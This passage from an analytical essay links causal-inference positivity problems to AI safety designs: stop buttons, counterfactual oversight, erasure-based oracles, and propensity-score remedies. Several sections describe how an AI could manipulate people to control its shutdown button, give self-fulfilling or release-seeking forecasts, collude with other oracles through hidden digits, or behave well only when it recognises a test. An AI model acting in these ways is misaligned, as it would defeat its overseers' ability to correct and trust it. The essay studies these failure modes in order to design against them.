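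This is a practical violation of positivity, since a run of ten coincidences can occur in training but almost never does. More training would fix this, but it would take about 10 billion episodes on average to produce one run of ten, and $10^{20}$ to produce a run of twenty. A single reaction takes only ten episodes, so tailcalled still thought the method could work for a stop button under some conditions, provided that the AI stops at the first sign that somebody wants it to, even if that person then changes their mind.

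tailcalled drew a general rule from the example. When an objective averages over imagined possibilities, what actually happens should have the same statistical properties as those possibilities, and shouldn't look like an enormous coincidence among them. Taylor had made a similar diagnosis of the die inside the button in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*.

### Making the imagined people more realistic

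The follow-up considers two repairs and rejects both. The designers could score the AI by its worst result over all imagined people, so that rare cases count in full, but tailcalled expected the worst cases to be too extreme to be useful. They could also make the imagined people more like real ones. But when real people react depends on what the AI does, so a realistic simulation gives the AI some of the control over people's wishes that the objective was meant to remove.

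In a later comment, tailcalled considered a compromise. Designers would record how people really react to the current policy, alter the reactions so that people do or don't try to stop the AI, and then improve the policy while holding the altered reactions fixed. The AI would get no credit for changing them. However, once people adapted to the improved policy, it might be worse than the old one, and the process could cycle indefinitely. tailcalled didn't expect to prove much about it.

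Ryan Carey had already worked on a related problem in *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility* (2018). He started from an objective that imposes both states of the button and gives each a fixed weight, which leads to the same bad bets as Taylor's die.

Carey's first idea was to weight each state by its probability under a fixed reference policy. These weights don't depend on the agent's own policy, so the agent can't shift them and no longer accepts those bets. But if the agent wrongly models a press of the stop button as nearly impossible, its score barely rewards being ready to shut down. Carey called this objection fatal, because people want a stop button precisely for cases in which the AI has gone wrong.

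Carey therefore reserved a minimum share of the score for the case in which somebody presses the button. If that share is 5% and money is equally useful for both of the agent's goals, the agent will pay up to 5 cents for a coupon that pays a dollar after a press, even when it is rightly certain that nobody will press the button. He saw no way to avoid such bets while always giving shutdown some weight. He judged them acceptable if shutting down takes few resources, because the agent then has little reason to neglect its other work to prepare for it.

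The reference policy wouldn't fix the meal planner's problem, because the realistic frequencies it supplies describe how people respond to a different agent. If the reference robot always keeps clear of spills, its supervisors seldom want to stop it, so the weights contain little information about supervisors who watch a robot drive towards a spill.

### Conditioning on what people really want

tailcalled later proposed a different way to keep the imagined people realistic. Let $S$ be the condition that people really do want to press the button, and $F$ the condition that they don't. The subscripts still mark imposed wishes. For either condition $C$, define

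$$\text{Control}(C) = E[B_s \mid C] + E[V_f \mid C],$$

and let the AI maximise

$$U = \text{Control}(S) + \text{Control}(F).$$

The first formula measures how much people control the AI in the situations that $C$ picks out, that is, whether it would stop if they wanted it to and do its job if they didn't. Adding the two means that people should have this control whether they object to the AI or are content. Conditioning selects from ordinary futures, in which people react to what the AI does, so the objective no longer treats a reaction as a coincidence. Conditioning also allows much smaller interventions on people's behaviour.

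Soon afterwards, tailcalled raised a problem with it. Suppose the AI seizes the stop button in public and starts mass-producing paperclips. Given $S$, people soon try to stop it. The AI can then quickly find out whether the simulation has overridden their wish, and stop unless it has. So only Control($F$) counts against the plan, and this term requires a future in which nobody objects to an obviously dangerous machine. tailcalled's best explanation for such a future was something like a black hole swallowing the Earth. $V$ would be low in that case, so the AI would avoid the plan. tailcalled didn't consider this sane reasoning and wanted a principled fix.

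The protection is fragile because half of the formula depends on the rare futures in which people don't object. Suppose people fail to object to the plan once in a million times, and nine of ten such cases are disasters in which $V$ is 0, while in the tenth it is 1. Then $E[V_f \mid F]$ is 0.1, and the AI has a strong reason to behave. But if people usually fail to object because every camera and phone happened to fail, the work goes well and $E[V_f \mid F]$ is close to 1. If a plan made objections certain, $F$ would have probability zero and $E[V_f \mid F]$ would be undefined, as in the utility indifference of Soares and colleagues.

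tailcalled also suspected that conditioning could bring back the incentive to manipulate people, because the AI's policy now affects which futures fall under $S$ and which under $F$, but couldn't immediately construct a case. A lottery ticket provides one. Suppose the ticket has a 10% chance of winning, $V_f$ is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and the button always works, so $B_s$ is 1. If people's wishes have nothing to do with the lottery, each Control term is 1.1 and the total is 2.2. Now let the AI annoy people whenever the ticket wins and charm them whenever it loses. Given $S$, the ticket has always won, so Control($S$) is 2. Given $F$, it has always lost, so Control($F$) is 1. The total rises to 3, although the ticket wins no more often than before.

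A commenter made a similar calculation for a later design, the two-part AI in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. The two parts must agree on every action. One part's objective is to work, and it assumes that the shutdown button stays up. The other's objective is to shut down, and it assumes that somebody presses the button. The commenter considered three equally likely futures. Somebody presses the button in the first and nobody does in the second, and both futures are worth 0 to each part. In the third, the AI itself controls the button, and the outcome is worth 6 to the working part and −6 to the shutdown part.

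Suppose both parts evaluate plans with ordinary conditional expectations. If the AI would press the button in the third future, the expected value is 0 for the working part and −3 for the shutdown part, the average of 0 and −6. If the AI would leave the button alone, the expected values are 3 and 0. The second plan is better for both parts, so they agree to manipulate the button. The proposal's actual rule imposes the state of the button instead of conditioning on it. Under that rule, the expected values are 2 for the working part and −2 for the shutdown part whichever plan the AI follows, so neither part has a reason to prefer one plan. The commenter accepted that the calculation had assumed an ordinary conditional. tailcalled's repair uses both operations, and the lottery ticket example relies on its ordinary conditional.

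The repair also makes the gap in the warehouse log matter more. The term $E[V_f \mid F]$ is easy to estimate, because it concerns the 810 days on which nobody tried to stop the robot, and those were worth 0.8 on average. But $E[V_f \mid S]$ is the value that the other 190 days would have had if nobody had tried. Ninety of them were ordinary days, which would have been worth 0.8 if exchangeability holds, and 100 were spill days with an unknown average value $x$:

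$$E[V_f \mid S] = \frac{90 \times 0.8 + 100x}{190} \approx 0.38 + 0.53x.$$

This could be anything from 0.38 to 0.91. In the original objective, the unsupported spill days make up 10% of the $V_f$ term. In the repaired one, they make up 53% of one of the two $V_f$ terms and none of the other, or about 26% of the two together. Conditioning on $S$ selects the days on which supervisors object, and they object mainly because of spills.

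## Designs that create the missing data at random

tailcalled's repaired objective gives spill days more weight but adds no data about them. To get such data, people could let the missing option happen now and then and leave the timing to chance. If every case has the same small probability of receiving the option, positivity holds by design. So does exchangeability, because a coin toss shares no causes with the outcome.

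### Asking a person once in 100,000 decisions

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied this idea to human supervision. Whenever his system needs guidance, it tosses a coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. It gives a person the relevant context and asks for feedback only if the coin lands heads, and that feedback can arrive long after the decision. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if it had landed heads and acts on that prediction.

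A million decisions then require about ten consultations, so one person can oversee many machines and spend hours on a judgement that a machine has to make in seconds. The coin also turns the counterfactual "what would a person have said if asked?" into an ordinary conditional prediction, provided the system can't foresee the toss. Heads is possible in every situation, so the condition never has probability zero.

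A system that understands people well might need to consult them very rarely. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them. Christiano kept the consultations anyway, because people who are never asked forget what they are supposed to do, and because the predictor needs some contact with the people it predicts. If the predictor is very good, almost anything that goes wrong is a mistake the person would have made too. But consulting people at random doesn't make the system cooperative, and a system that tried to exclude people would have as many opportunities to do so as before.

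In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares this scheme with the usual approach, in which engineers collect and label examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The examples can go out of date, or they can contain a coincidence that doesn't hold after deployment. If every spill in a robot's training data was green, the robot could learn to stop for green liquid and later drive through a clear spill.

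Christiano proposes training the system throughout its use on a random sample of the cases it meets, drawn only after the system has made its decision. Clear spills then enter the sample in proportion to how often the robot meets them. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't treat the sampled cases differently, so good average behaviour on them implies good average behaviour on the rest.

Randomisation also solves D'Amour and colleagues' problem of overlap in long histories, because no amount of camera footage helps predict a well-made random number.

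The data record people's judgement, though. If the coin came up heads on a spill day, a supervisor would say the robot should stop, but the log would contain nothing about how the day would have gone if the robot had carried on.

### Hiding the answer

A similar design collects data about outcomes. In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Its answers can still change the world. For example, if everybody believes a forecast that a share price will collapse, it probably will. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has a reason to give self-fulfilling answers, or even to talk people into releasing it.

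Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove this reason with a random erasure event. Somebody asks about a measurable quantity $F$, such as a share price in three months' time, and the oracle produces an answer $o$. Usually the erasure event $E$ doesn't happen. The oracle then gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. If $E$ does happen, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the true value of $F$ and scores the answer. The reward is

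$$R = I(E)\,S(F,o),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by giving its true expectation. With $S = -(F-o)^2$, the expected score after an erasure is

$$E[S \mid E] = -\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - \left(E[F \mid E] - o\right)^2.$$

Nobody reads $o$ after an erasure, so the oracle can't influence $F$ and can only shrink the second term. It does best by answering $E[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ when nobody reads the answer. The oracle gets no reward for a message that persuades people to release it, because they read the message only after the oracle has received a reward of zero.

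To test the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn between 0 and 25 if nobody read a forecast. If the public read one, the profit became 70% of this baseline plus 60% of the forecast, so a company with a baseline of 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error on those fell to zero. Its forecasts were still wrong when people read them, because even a perfect counterfactual forecast differs from the resulting profit by 30% of the baseline. This gives a mean squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies.

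Events have to settle the question even when nobody sees the oracle's answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people still test the treatment after an erasure. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered 1,000 dollars for good oracle questions, considers how to choose among a million research projects. People ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others, and they commit to funding two random teams for a year and comparing their results if the answer is erased. But each erasure tests only two of the million projects, so the oracle has to extrapolate for nearly all of them.

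Dai (2019) pointed out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that an erasure means the current episode was randomly picked for training. The method is the same as Christiano's, but uses the outcome of any measurable question in place of a person's feedback. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for this kind of oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work.

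### What hidden answers cost

At an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 questions yield about 100 scored answers, and people go without those 100 answers. Suppose the oracle has to learn a single number from outcomes with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ questions at erasure rate $\varepsilon$, its standard error is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon n}}.$$

Halving this error takes four times as many hidden answers. The last column below is for a kind of question that comes up only ten times in the 10,000.

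| Erasure rate | Hidden and scored answers | Standard error | Chance of no scored answer of the uncommon kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.32σ | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.10σ | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.03σ | 35% |

The best rate depends on how bad errors and missing answers are. Suppose each hidden answer counts as a loss of 1, and each answer people read counts as a loss equal to its squared error in units of $\sigma^2$. Over 10,000 questions, the total loss is about $1/\varepsilon + 10{,}000\,\varepsilon$, which is 200 at a rate of 1% and about 1,010 at either 0.1% or 10%. Under these assumptions, the best rate for $n$ questions is $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.1% for a million questions, and Christiano's 0.001% would be best for ten billion decisions.

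This calculation treats all questions as alike. If the oracle must learn a separate number for the uncommon kind, $n$ is 10 and the best rate is about 32%. A single low rate therefore works well for routine questions but leaves the oracle nearly untrained on unusual ones, where people may most need its help.

At an erasure rate of 1%, the first scored answer arrives after about 100 questions on average, and until then people are reading answers from an untrained system. Designers could train the oracle on historical data first and use erasures only to keep it up to date.

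### Several oracles at once

Hiding one oracle's answer does not hide other oracles' answers. A commenter on Dai's post worried that several independent oracles would learn from one another's visible answers and still make manipulative forecasts.

The company that would earn 6 shows how far this could go. Suppose two firms each run an oracle with an independent 1% erasure rate, and the public responds to whichever forecast it can read. When one oracle trains on an erased episode, the public has usually read the other's forecast, so the profit it learns from is already inflated. If both settle on the same forecast $p$, then

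$$p = 0.99\,(4.2 + 0.6p) + 0.01 \times 6,$$

which gives about 10.4. A fully self-fulfilling forecast would be 10.5, so the two erasure schemes achieve almost nothing. Both oracles fall silent together only once in 10,000 questions.

The commenter proposed that all operators use the same random numbers. Both oracles' answers would then always be erased together, and the forecast would return to 6. This works only if every operator takes part. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

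Armstrong later described a worse possibility in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Two oracles that reason about each other could each use the least significant digits of an answer to give people the design of an AI that would reward the other oracle. He thought this would depend on the oracles' decision theories and incentives, and on people's security precautions. One commenter suggested that each oracle forecast a world in which every computation with the same logical structure as its own returns a blank. This would cover oracles the questioner has never heard of, but the commenter conceded that specifying what counts as a computation might be hard.

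### Forecasts for a world without the forecast

Even a single oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this premise becomes false as soon as somebody reads the answer. Armstrong had accepted this drawback in exchange for a safer oracle. It is minor for a forecast of an asteroid's path but serious for a forecast that investors will act on.

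Heitzig proposes that the oracle forecast what happens after people read its answer, but several answers may be self-fulfilling. In his example, announcing that a start-up has a 10% chance of success makes that true, and so does announcing 90%. An oracle that picks one makes a decision about the founder's future. He therefore has the oracle follow a fixed rule and report the smallest set of values that meets two conditions. Whichever part of the set readers act on, the result must fall within the set, and each value in the set must result from readers acting on some part of it.

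In simple cases, this is the range from the outcome with no answer to the value that repeated forecasts converge to. For the company, the forecasts would run 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report a range from 6 to 10.5. Computing this range requires knowing how people would react to every possible answer, and Heitzig assumes those reactions are known. Erasures provide data only on how people react when they get no answer.

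It would be easier to hide no answers and ask a model to assume that somebody deletes its answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that any probability could appear valid in response to such a question if the assumption contradicts the model's training data. This is the same problem as averaging an empty cell, where the average is undefined. Random erasure avoids it because some answers really are deleted.

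*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that it is never rewarded for the effects of releasing its answers. Separate code then uses explicit, audited criteria to choose among self-fulfilling answers. This design removes the same incentive that erasure does, without discarding any answers. But it doesn't create data, so it can't help with an option that never occurs in the dataset.

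### Beyond the current question

Erasure removes the incentive to manipulate readers only if the oracle's sole objective is its score on the current question. If the objective also included later scores, the oracle could use a visible answer to make later questions easier. Dai listed this among the problems the design leaves unsolved.

One commenter on the post imagined a training method that scrambles all of a model's parameters whenever it fails an episode and leaves them alone when it succeeds. Each update depends only on the current episode, yet the models that last are those that make future episodes go well. The reply was that most common algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best reward within each episode. Another commenter thought that training could still produce a model with aims beyond the current episode if such models are simpler or easier to find. Scores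 on hidden answers can't rule this out, because such a model may answer just as accurately until it gets a chance to influence something.

The automated scoring must also be secure, because nobody reads the answers it grades and so nobody would notice one that exploited a flaw in it. An oracle that could foresee the erasures would have no reason to give accurate answers when people would read them, just as the concert robot would disregard customers it knew staff hadn't checked.

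### Emergencies that nobody may create

An occasional missing forecast or unnecessary stop does little harm. If supervisors stopped the warehouse robot at random on 1% of the 900 ordinary days, they would lose 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 in value and learn a good deal about interruptions. They would lose much more by collecting data for the empty cell, because somebody would have to let the robot carry on during a real spill.

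The warehouse would need about 300 uninterrupted spills without an injury to be 95% confident that such spills injure somebody less than 1% of the time. If it randomly let the robot continue at 1% of spills, collecting those 300 would take about 30,000 spills. If the true injury rate were 10%, about 30 of the 300 would injure somebody.

It would be unethical to ignore stop requests in real emergencies to find out what follows, just as it would be unethical to randomly assign penicillin to allergic patients. This ethical rule keeps the option's probability at zero, so the violation is structural. Ignoring requests would also give the wrong data for tailcalled's $V_f$ term, as blocking the button did in Taylor's design.

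Forecasts can't get around the rule. Supervisors might ask a predictor what would happen under each of several actions and then take the best one, but they can only score the forecast for that action because they never see the outcomes of the others. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. A predictor scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome has an expected score of −0.69 if it is honest. If it claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time and is honest about the worse one, people choose the worse one. That action's outcome is easier to predict, so the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.

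Hudson cites an earlier result that giving every action some chance of being chosen restores honesty. But Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. Hudson's alternative rewards each of several predictors for being more accurate than the others, which removes the gain from steering the choice. The main theorem assumes that all the predictors already know the true probabilities. The method is therefore a solution for predictors that know what an uninterrupted spill leads to but might lie about it, whereas the warehouse's predictors don't know what it leads to.

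Christiano limits his own argument for random sampling in a similar way. In *Low stakes alignment*, he argues that continual retraining is enough when no small number of decisions matters much. His target is a total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, of at most the order of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T},$$

where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, $k$ is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from new data, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. With $\rho = 1$, $k = 100$ and a million decisions, this is about 100,000, or a tenth of the worst possible loss. If a single decision could cost a million, the same formula would allow a loss of 100 billion, so it would offer no protection.

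Randomisation is still acceptable where supervisors are unsure whether to stop the robot, for instance when it is near a few drops of an unknown liquid. This would provide data on cases closer to the dangerous spills, but estimates for those spills would still require extrapolation.

### Simulated emergencies

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposes training on invented cases for events too bad to allow even once. A judge, such as a quality analyst, reads a transcript of what an agent observed and did, then decides whether the agent's behaviour was catastrophic. The transcript needn't come from a real episode, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. The procedure searches for situations in which the agent behaves catastrophically, adds each one to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats until it finds no more.

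With unlimited searching, a competent learner provably ends up avoiding catastrophes. But the number of possible situations grows exponentially, so in practice a second AI would have to look for the dangerous ones. It might miss some that the real world later produces. A powerful agent's actions could also be catastrophic and still look harmless to a human judge. Christiano suggests using as the judge a team of people and AI systems that is together more competent than the agent.

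In the warehouse, this would provide many examples of a robot driving past a spill without hurting anyone. They would be good evidence about whether the robot obeys a stop request in the situations the designers thought of, but weaker evidence about the value of a spill day when nobody stops the robot, because the outcome would come from the judge's opinion or the simulator's physics. A drill with real liquid and staff would reproduce the physics better, but staff who know it is a drill may not behave as they would in an emergency.

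The learner may also be able to tell the tests from real cases, whereas Christiano's random sample was trustworthy because the learner couldn't tell the training cases from the others. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when somebody is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Suppose a robot handles 300 simulated spills without a failure. If it can't distinguish them from real ones, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. If it recognised 270 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 30 count, and the limit rises to nearly 10%. If it recognised them all, the 300 successes put no limit on its failure rate at real spills.

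Failures in a training simulation are more informative because they show designers something to fix, but *Online learning 2* points out that allowing them is unacceptable if the system can escape the simulation.

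## Simulations and reanalyses of statistical remedies

When creating the missing cases would be too dangerous, researchers must rely on existing records, and statisticians have developed several methods for this.

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from simulations and reanalyses. In a simulation, statisticians invent a population, so they know the true effect and can count how often a method finds it. But they also choose how outcomes depend on the features of each case, and a convenient choice can make a method look better than it is. A reanalysis uses real data, but usually nobody knows the true effect among cases that never received one of the options. In nearly all of this work, the analyst's choice of method does not affect which cases occur, because doctors treated the patients years earlier.

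### Dropping, capping and reweighting

Suppose a new warehouse log covers 1,000 days of three kinds. A day on which supervisors stop the robot is always worth 0.1.

| Kind of day | Days | Chance that nobody tries to stop the robot | Average value if nobody tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Puddle of unknown liquid | 300 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Chemical spill | 100 | 0.02 | 0 |

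The estimand is the average gain from leaving the robot alone instead of stopping it, and its true value is 0.53. Inverse probability weighting recovers that value, but again relies on two spill days, each weighted 50.

Three common remedies reduce the influence of those two days. Trimming drops every case whose propensity score $e$ lies outside a range from $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$. Truncation keeps the case but replaces a score below $\alpha$ with $\alpha$, which caps the weight at $1/\alpha$, and does the same at the upper end. Overlap weights need no threshold. A case that received the option gets the weight $1-e$ and any other case gets $e$, so no weight exceeds 1. All three amount to estimating

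$$\tau_h = \frac{E[h(X)\,\tau(X)]}{E[h(X)]},$$

where $\tau(X)$ is the average effect among cases with features $X$, and $h(X)$ is how much those cases count. Ordinary weighting has $h = 1$ for everybody. Trimming has $h = 1$ inside the range and 0 outside. Overlap weights have $h = e(1-e)$, which is largest when both options were equally likely.

| Method | Estimated gain | Change if one of the two spill days had been worth 1 |
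|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 0.53 | 0.050 |
| Truncation at 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.011 |
| Overlap weights | 0.56 | 0.006 |
| Trimming at 0.1 | 0.60 | 0 |

All three remedies give steadier estimates than full weighting, but they estimate different quantities. The trimmed figure of 0.60 is exactly right for the 900 days without a spill. The overlap figure of 0.56 is right for a hypothetical warehouse where a puddle day counts about one and a half times as much as an ordinary day and a spill day hardly counts. Truncation is still meant to cover all 1,000 days, so its figure of 0.58 is off by 0.05. If nobody had ever left the robot alone at a spill, truncation would give 0.60, the same as trimming, because there would be no such day whose weight it could cap.

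Crump and colleagues proposed the usual trimming threshold of 0.1 in 2009 because it comes close to minimising the variance of the estimate. In *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generally consider thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2 and note that the literature has no clear criterion for choosing one.

They also compared the methods in a simulation. They calculated the true effects from ten million simulated people, then generated 1,000 data sets of 2,000 people each, in which the treatment helped some people far more than others. When overlap was poor, 95% confidence intervals for the average effect in the whole population contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, even with a correct propensity score model, while the intervals for trimming and overlap weights reached 95% coverage. Overlap weights and closely related weights also had the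 smallest and most stable errors.

This result depends on Liu and colleagues' choice to compare each method with the true value of its own estimand. By that standard, an overlap estimate of 0.56 in the warehouse would count as perfect. The simulation shows that overlap weights estimate their own estimand well, but not that the estimate is close to 0.53. Most intervals also missed their target coverage when the propensity model left out squared terms and interactions. A machine-learning ensemble that included the correct model improved some of the results but didn't fully correct them.

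Overlap weights can make estimates much more stable on real data. Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of smoking on blood lead from a US health survey of 3,340 people, 679 of them smokers. A few smokers looked so much like typical non-smokers that full weighting gave them very large weights. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is the number of equally weighted people who would carry as much information. For the smokers, it was 198 under full weighting and 622 under overlap weights. The overlap estimate was an increase of 0.84 micrograms per decilitre, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.01. Full weighting gave nearly the same figure, while truncation gave noticeably different ones. The true effect is unknown, so these results don't show which method came closest.

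### How the method changes the population

*Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* illustrates the choice of method with the health records of diabetic patients with colon cancer, using them to assess whether the diabetes drug metformin affects the cancer's return. It stresses, among other things, how the analyst defines overlap and which patients the result then applies to.

Some invented figures show how much the estimated benefit can depend on the remedy. Suppose 60% of the patients have healthy kidneys and a 70% chance of receiving metformin, which lowers their risk of recurrence by 10 percentage points. Another 30% have mildly impaired kidneys, a 15% chance of receiving it and a benefit of 4 points. The remaining 10% have severe kidney disease, so no doctor prescribes it. Trimming at 0.1 gives a benefit of 8 points for the first two groups, who make up 90% of the patients. Trimming at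 0.2 gives 10 points for the first group alone, and overlap weights give 8.6 points for a weighted mix of these two groups. A model that continues the downward trend, from 10 to 4 to −2, gives 7 points for all patients, but this is the average effect of a policy that includes giving the drug to people it might harm.

Trimming is probably the right choice for the patients with severe kidney disease, since no doctor is considering metformin for them. But in the warehouse, trimming removes the days on which the question matters most.

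A threshold can also miss a structural violation. Liu and colleagues studied 196 transgender women in South Africa to estimate how a history of sex work affects the chance of having HIV. They suspected that some of the women without this history would almost never have taken up sex work, so they trimmed at 0.05. Among the women without the history who remained in the analysis, the estimated increase in risk was 19 percentage points, with an interval from 4 to 42. But the effective sample size was the same with and without trimming, so the threshold probably removed nobody. They estimated the scores with logistic regression, which gives everyone a probability above zero, even people for whom the option is impossible. The choice of population also affected the conclusion. The average effects for all the women and for those with a history of sex work were not statistically significant, while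 most of the effects for alternative populations were.

*Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compares natalizumab and fingolimod, two drugs for multiple sclerosis, to test how including cases that violate positivity affects the results. It added patients who had started natalizumab before fingolimod was available, for a total of 7,118. With weighting, the comparison of relapses stayed about the same, but the estimated difference in worsening disability became much smaller. With matching, which pairs each patient with a similar one who took the other drug, the disability results changed less and the difference in relapses became much larger. With the early patients included, the ratio of relapse counts by assigned drug was 1.49 with matching and 0.92 with weighting, so the two methods favoured different drugs. Part of this gap may be legitimate, because matching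 estimated the effect for treated patients and weighting estimated it for everyone.

### Keeping the original question

Some recent methods limit extreme weights and still estimate the effect for the whole population. They start from a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of outcomes with a model of propensity scores. With enough overlap, it gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. For the option of leaving the robot alone, each day contributes

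$$\hat\mu(X) + \frac{I(A=f)\,(Y-\hat\mu(X))}{\max\{\hat e(X),\,b\}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu(X)$ is the predicted value of an uninterrupted day. The second term corrects the model using its prediction errors on days that were uninterrupted, and $b$ caps the weight of each error. Fixing $b$ at 0.1 would leave a permanent bias if the outcome model were wrong. Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, instead lets $b$ shrink as the sample grows. No single case dominates if $b$ shrinks slowly enough, and the bias becomes negligible compared with random error if it also shrinks quickly enough.

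Dorn tested this on simulated populations in which about 2.5% of cases had a propensity score below 0.01. A test at the 5% level should reject the true value 5% of the time.

| Method | False rejections with 1,000 cases | False rejections with 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Capped weights alone | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| Capped weights with an outcome model | 8.8% | 5.3% |

Without a cap, the typical error was in the hundreds of millions with 1,000 cases and more than $10^{15}$ with 100,000, although the outcomes were mostly single-digit numbers. A larger sample is more likely to contain a case with an extremely small estimated propensity score.

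Dorn's simulated outcomes are fairly easy to model because they fall in a straight line as the propensity score rises. A curve fitted to the common cases continues smoothly into the rare ones. Even so, with 1,000 cases, a handful of treated people with low scores could pull the curve well away from the true outcomes. A sudden change in outcomes near a score of zero would have been a much harder test.

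Dorn also reanalysed data on 5,735 seriously ill hospital patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart. Crump and colleagues had used the same data to illustrate their threshold. Compared with trimming at 0.1, the method with a shrinking cap raised the estimated harm by 0.17 standard errors and the standard error by 5.1%. In this case, estimating the effect for all the patients reduced precision only slightly.

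Ma, Sant’Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, show that trimming a doubly robust estimator destroys the protection that gives it its name. The weighted errors are what repair a bad outcome model, and trimming removes them exactly where overlap is thin. Their remedy is to trim and then estimate what the trimmed cases would have contributed. Let $B$ be the prediction error for a case that received the option and 0 for any other case, and let $\xi(a)$ be the average of $B$ among cases with propensity score $a$. The simplest version of the corrected average is

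$$E\left[\frac{B}{e}\,I(e \ge h)\right] + \Pr[e < h]\;\xi'(0).$$

The first term is the ordinary trimmed average. Nobody with a score of zero receives the option, so $\xi(0) = 0$. For scores close to zero, the ratio $\xi(a)/a$ is therefore close to the slope $\xi'(0)$. Ma and colleagues estimate this slope by fitting a low-degree polynomial to $\xi$ and recommend a threshold $h$ of 0.05.

In the warehouse, the correction would fill in the missing data for spill days by extending the trend in prediction errors across days when supervisors were less and less likely to leave the robot alone. This is still extrapolation, but along the propensity score instead of the size of the spill.

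They tested it on 10,000 simulated data sets of 10,000 cases each, with a true effect of zero. The design compared changes over time between a treated group and a comparison group. The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect when the outcome model was wrong and the propensity model was right.

| Trimming threshold | Ordinary trimming | Trimming with bias correction |
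|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 94.2% |
| 0.025 | 87.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.05 | 71.1% | 94.7% |
| 0.10 | 33.8% | 94.8% |

When the outcome model was right and the propensity model was wrong, coverage was only 75.6% without trimming. Trimming at any of the thresholds restored it to about 95%, with or without the correction. An analyst seldom knows which model is wrong, so the corrected version is the safer choice in this simulation.

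Ma and colleagues then reanalysed four real data sets. The most striking result concerns 401(k) plans, retirement savings accounts offered by American employers. Without trimming, they estimated that taking part in a plan lowers a household's net financial assets by 13,042 dollars (standard error 16,223). Two of the 9,910 observations, with weights of about 31 and 98, caused most of the instability. With trimming and correction, the estimate became a gain of 8,864 dollars (standard error 2,471), in line with earlier studies. Only seven observations fell in the trimmed region, so the improvement came from removing noise, and the result is only a weak test of the extrapolation.

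The method also gave tighter estimates in the other three reanalyses. In a study of how expanding Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, affected deaths, the average width of the confidence bands fell from 53 to 17 deaths per 100,000 people. In Brazil, the estimates became precise enough to track an increase of about one mental health practitioner per 10,000 people after community care centres opened.

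The fourth reanalysis measured the gap in test scores between Black and white two-year-olds, adjusted for family background. The estimate fell from 0.306 to 0.175 standard deviations, and its standard error from 0.072 to 0.025. About 35% of the children belonged to groups below the threshold, mainly because some interviewers had seen children who were almost all of one race. Ma and colleagues argue that the correction is still adequate because these interviewers visited families of all kinds, so the trimmed children aren't a distinct population. This argument is plausible for interviewers, but it doesn't apply to spill days, because they are a distinct kind of day.

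Both methods require every propensity score to be above zero. Liu and colleagues say that earlier methods whose bias disappears as samples grow share this requirement, so they can handle practical violations but not structural ones.

### Putting a price on extrapolation

Ideally, an extrapolated estimate would become more uncertain the farther it is from the data. When ordinary regression fits a straight line, the margin of error grows with distance only to a limited degree, because it assumes that the true relationship is a straight line everywhere.

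*Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (Zhu, Mitra and Roy, 2021) uses a more flexible model, a Gaussian process, in which the outcomes of similar cases are strongly correlated and the correlation fades towards zero as the cases become less alike. In a common version, the correlation at distance $d$ is $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls with distance.

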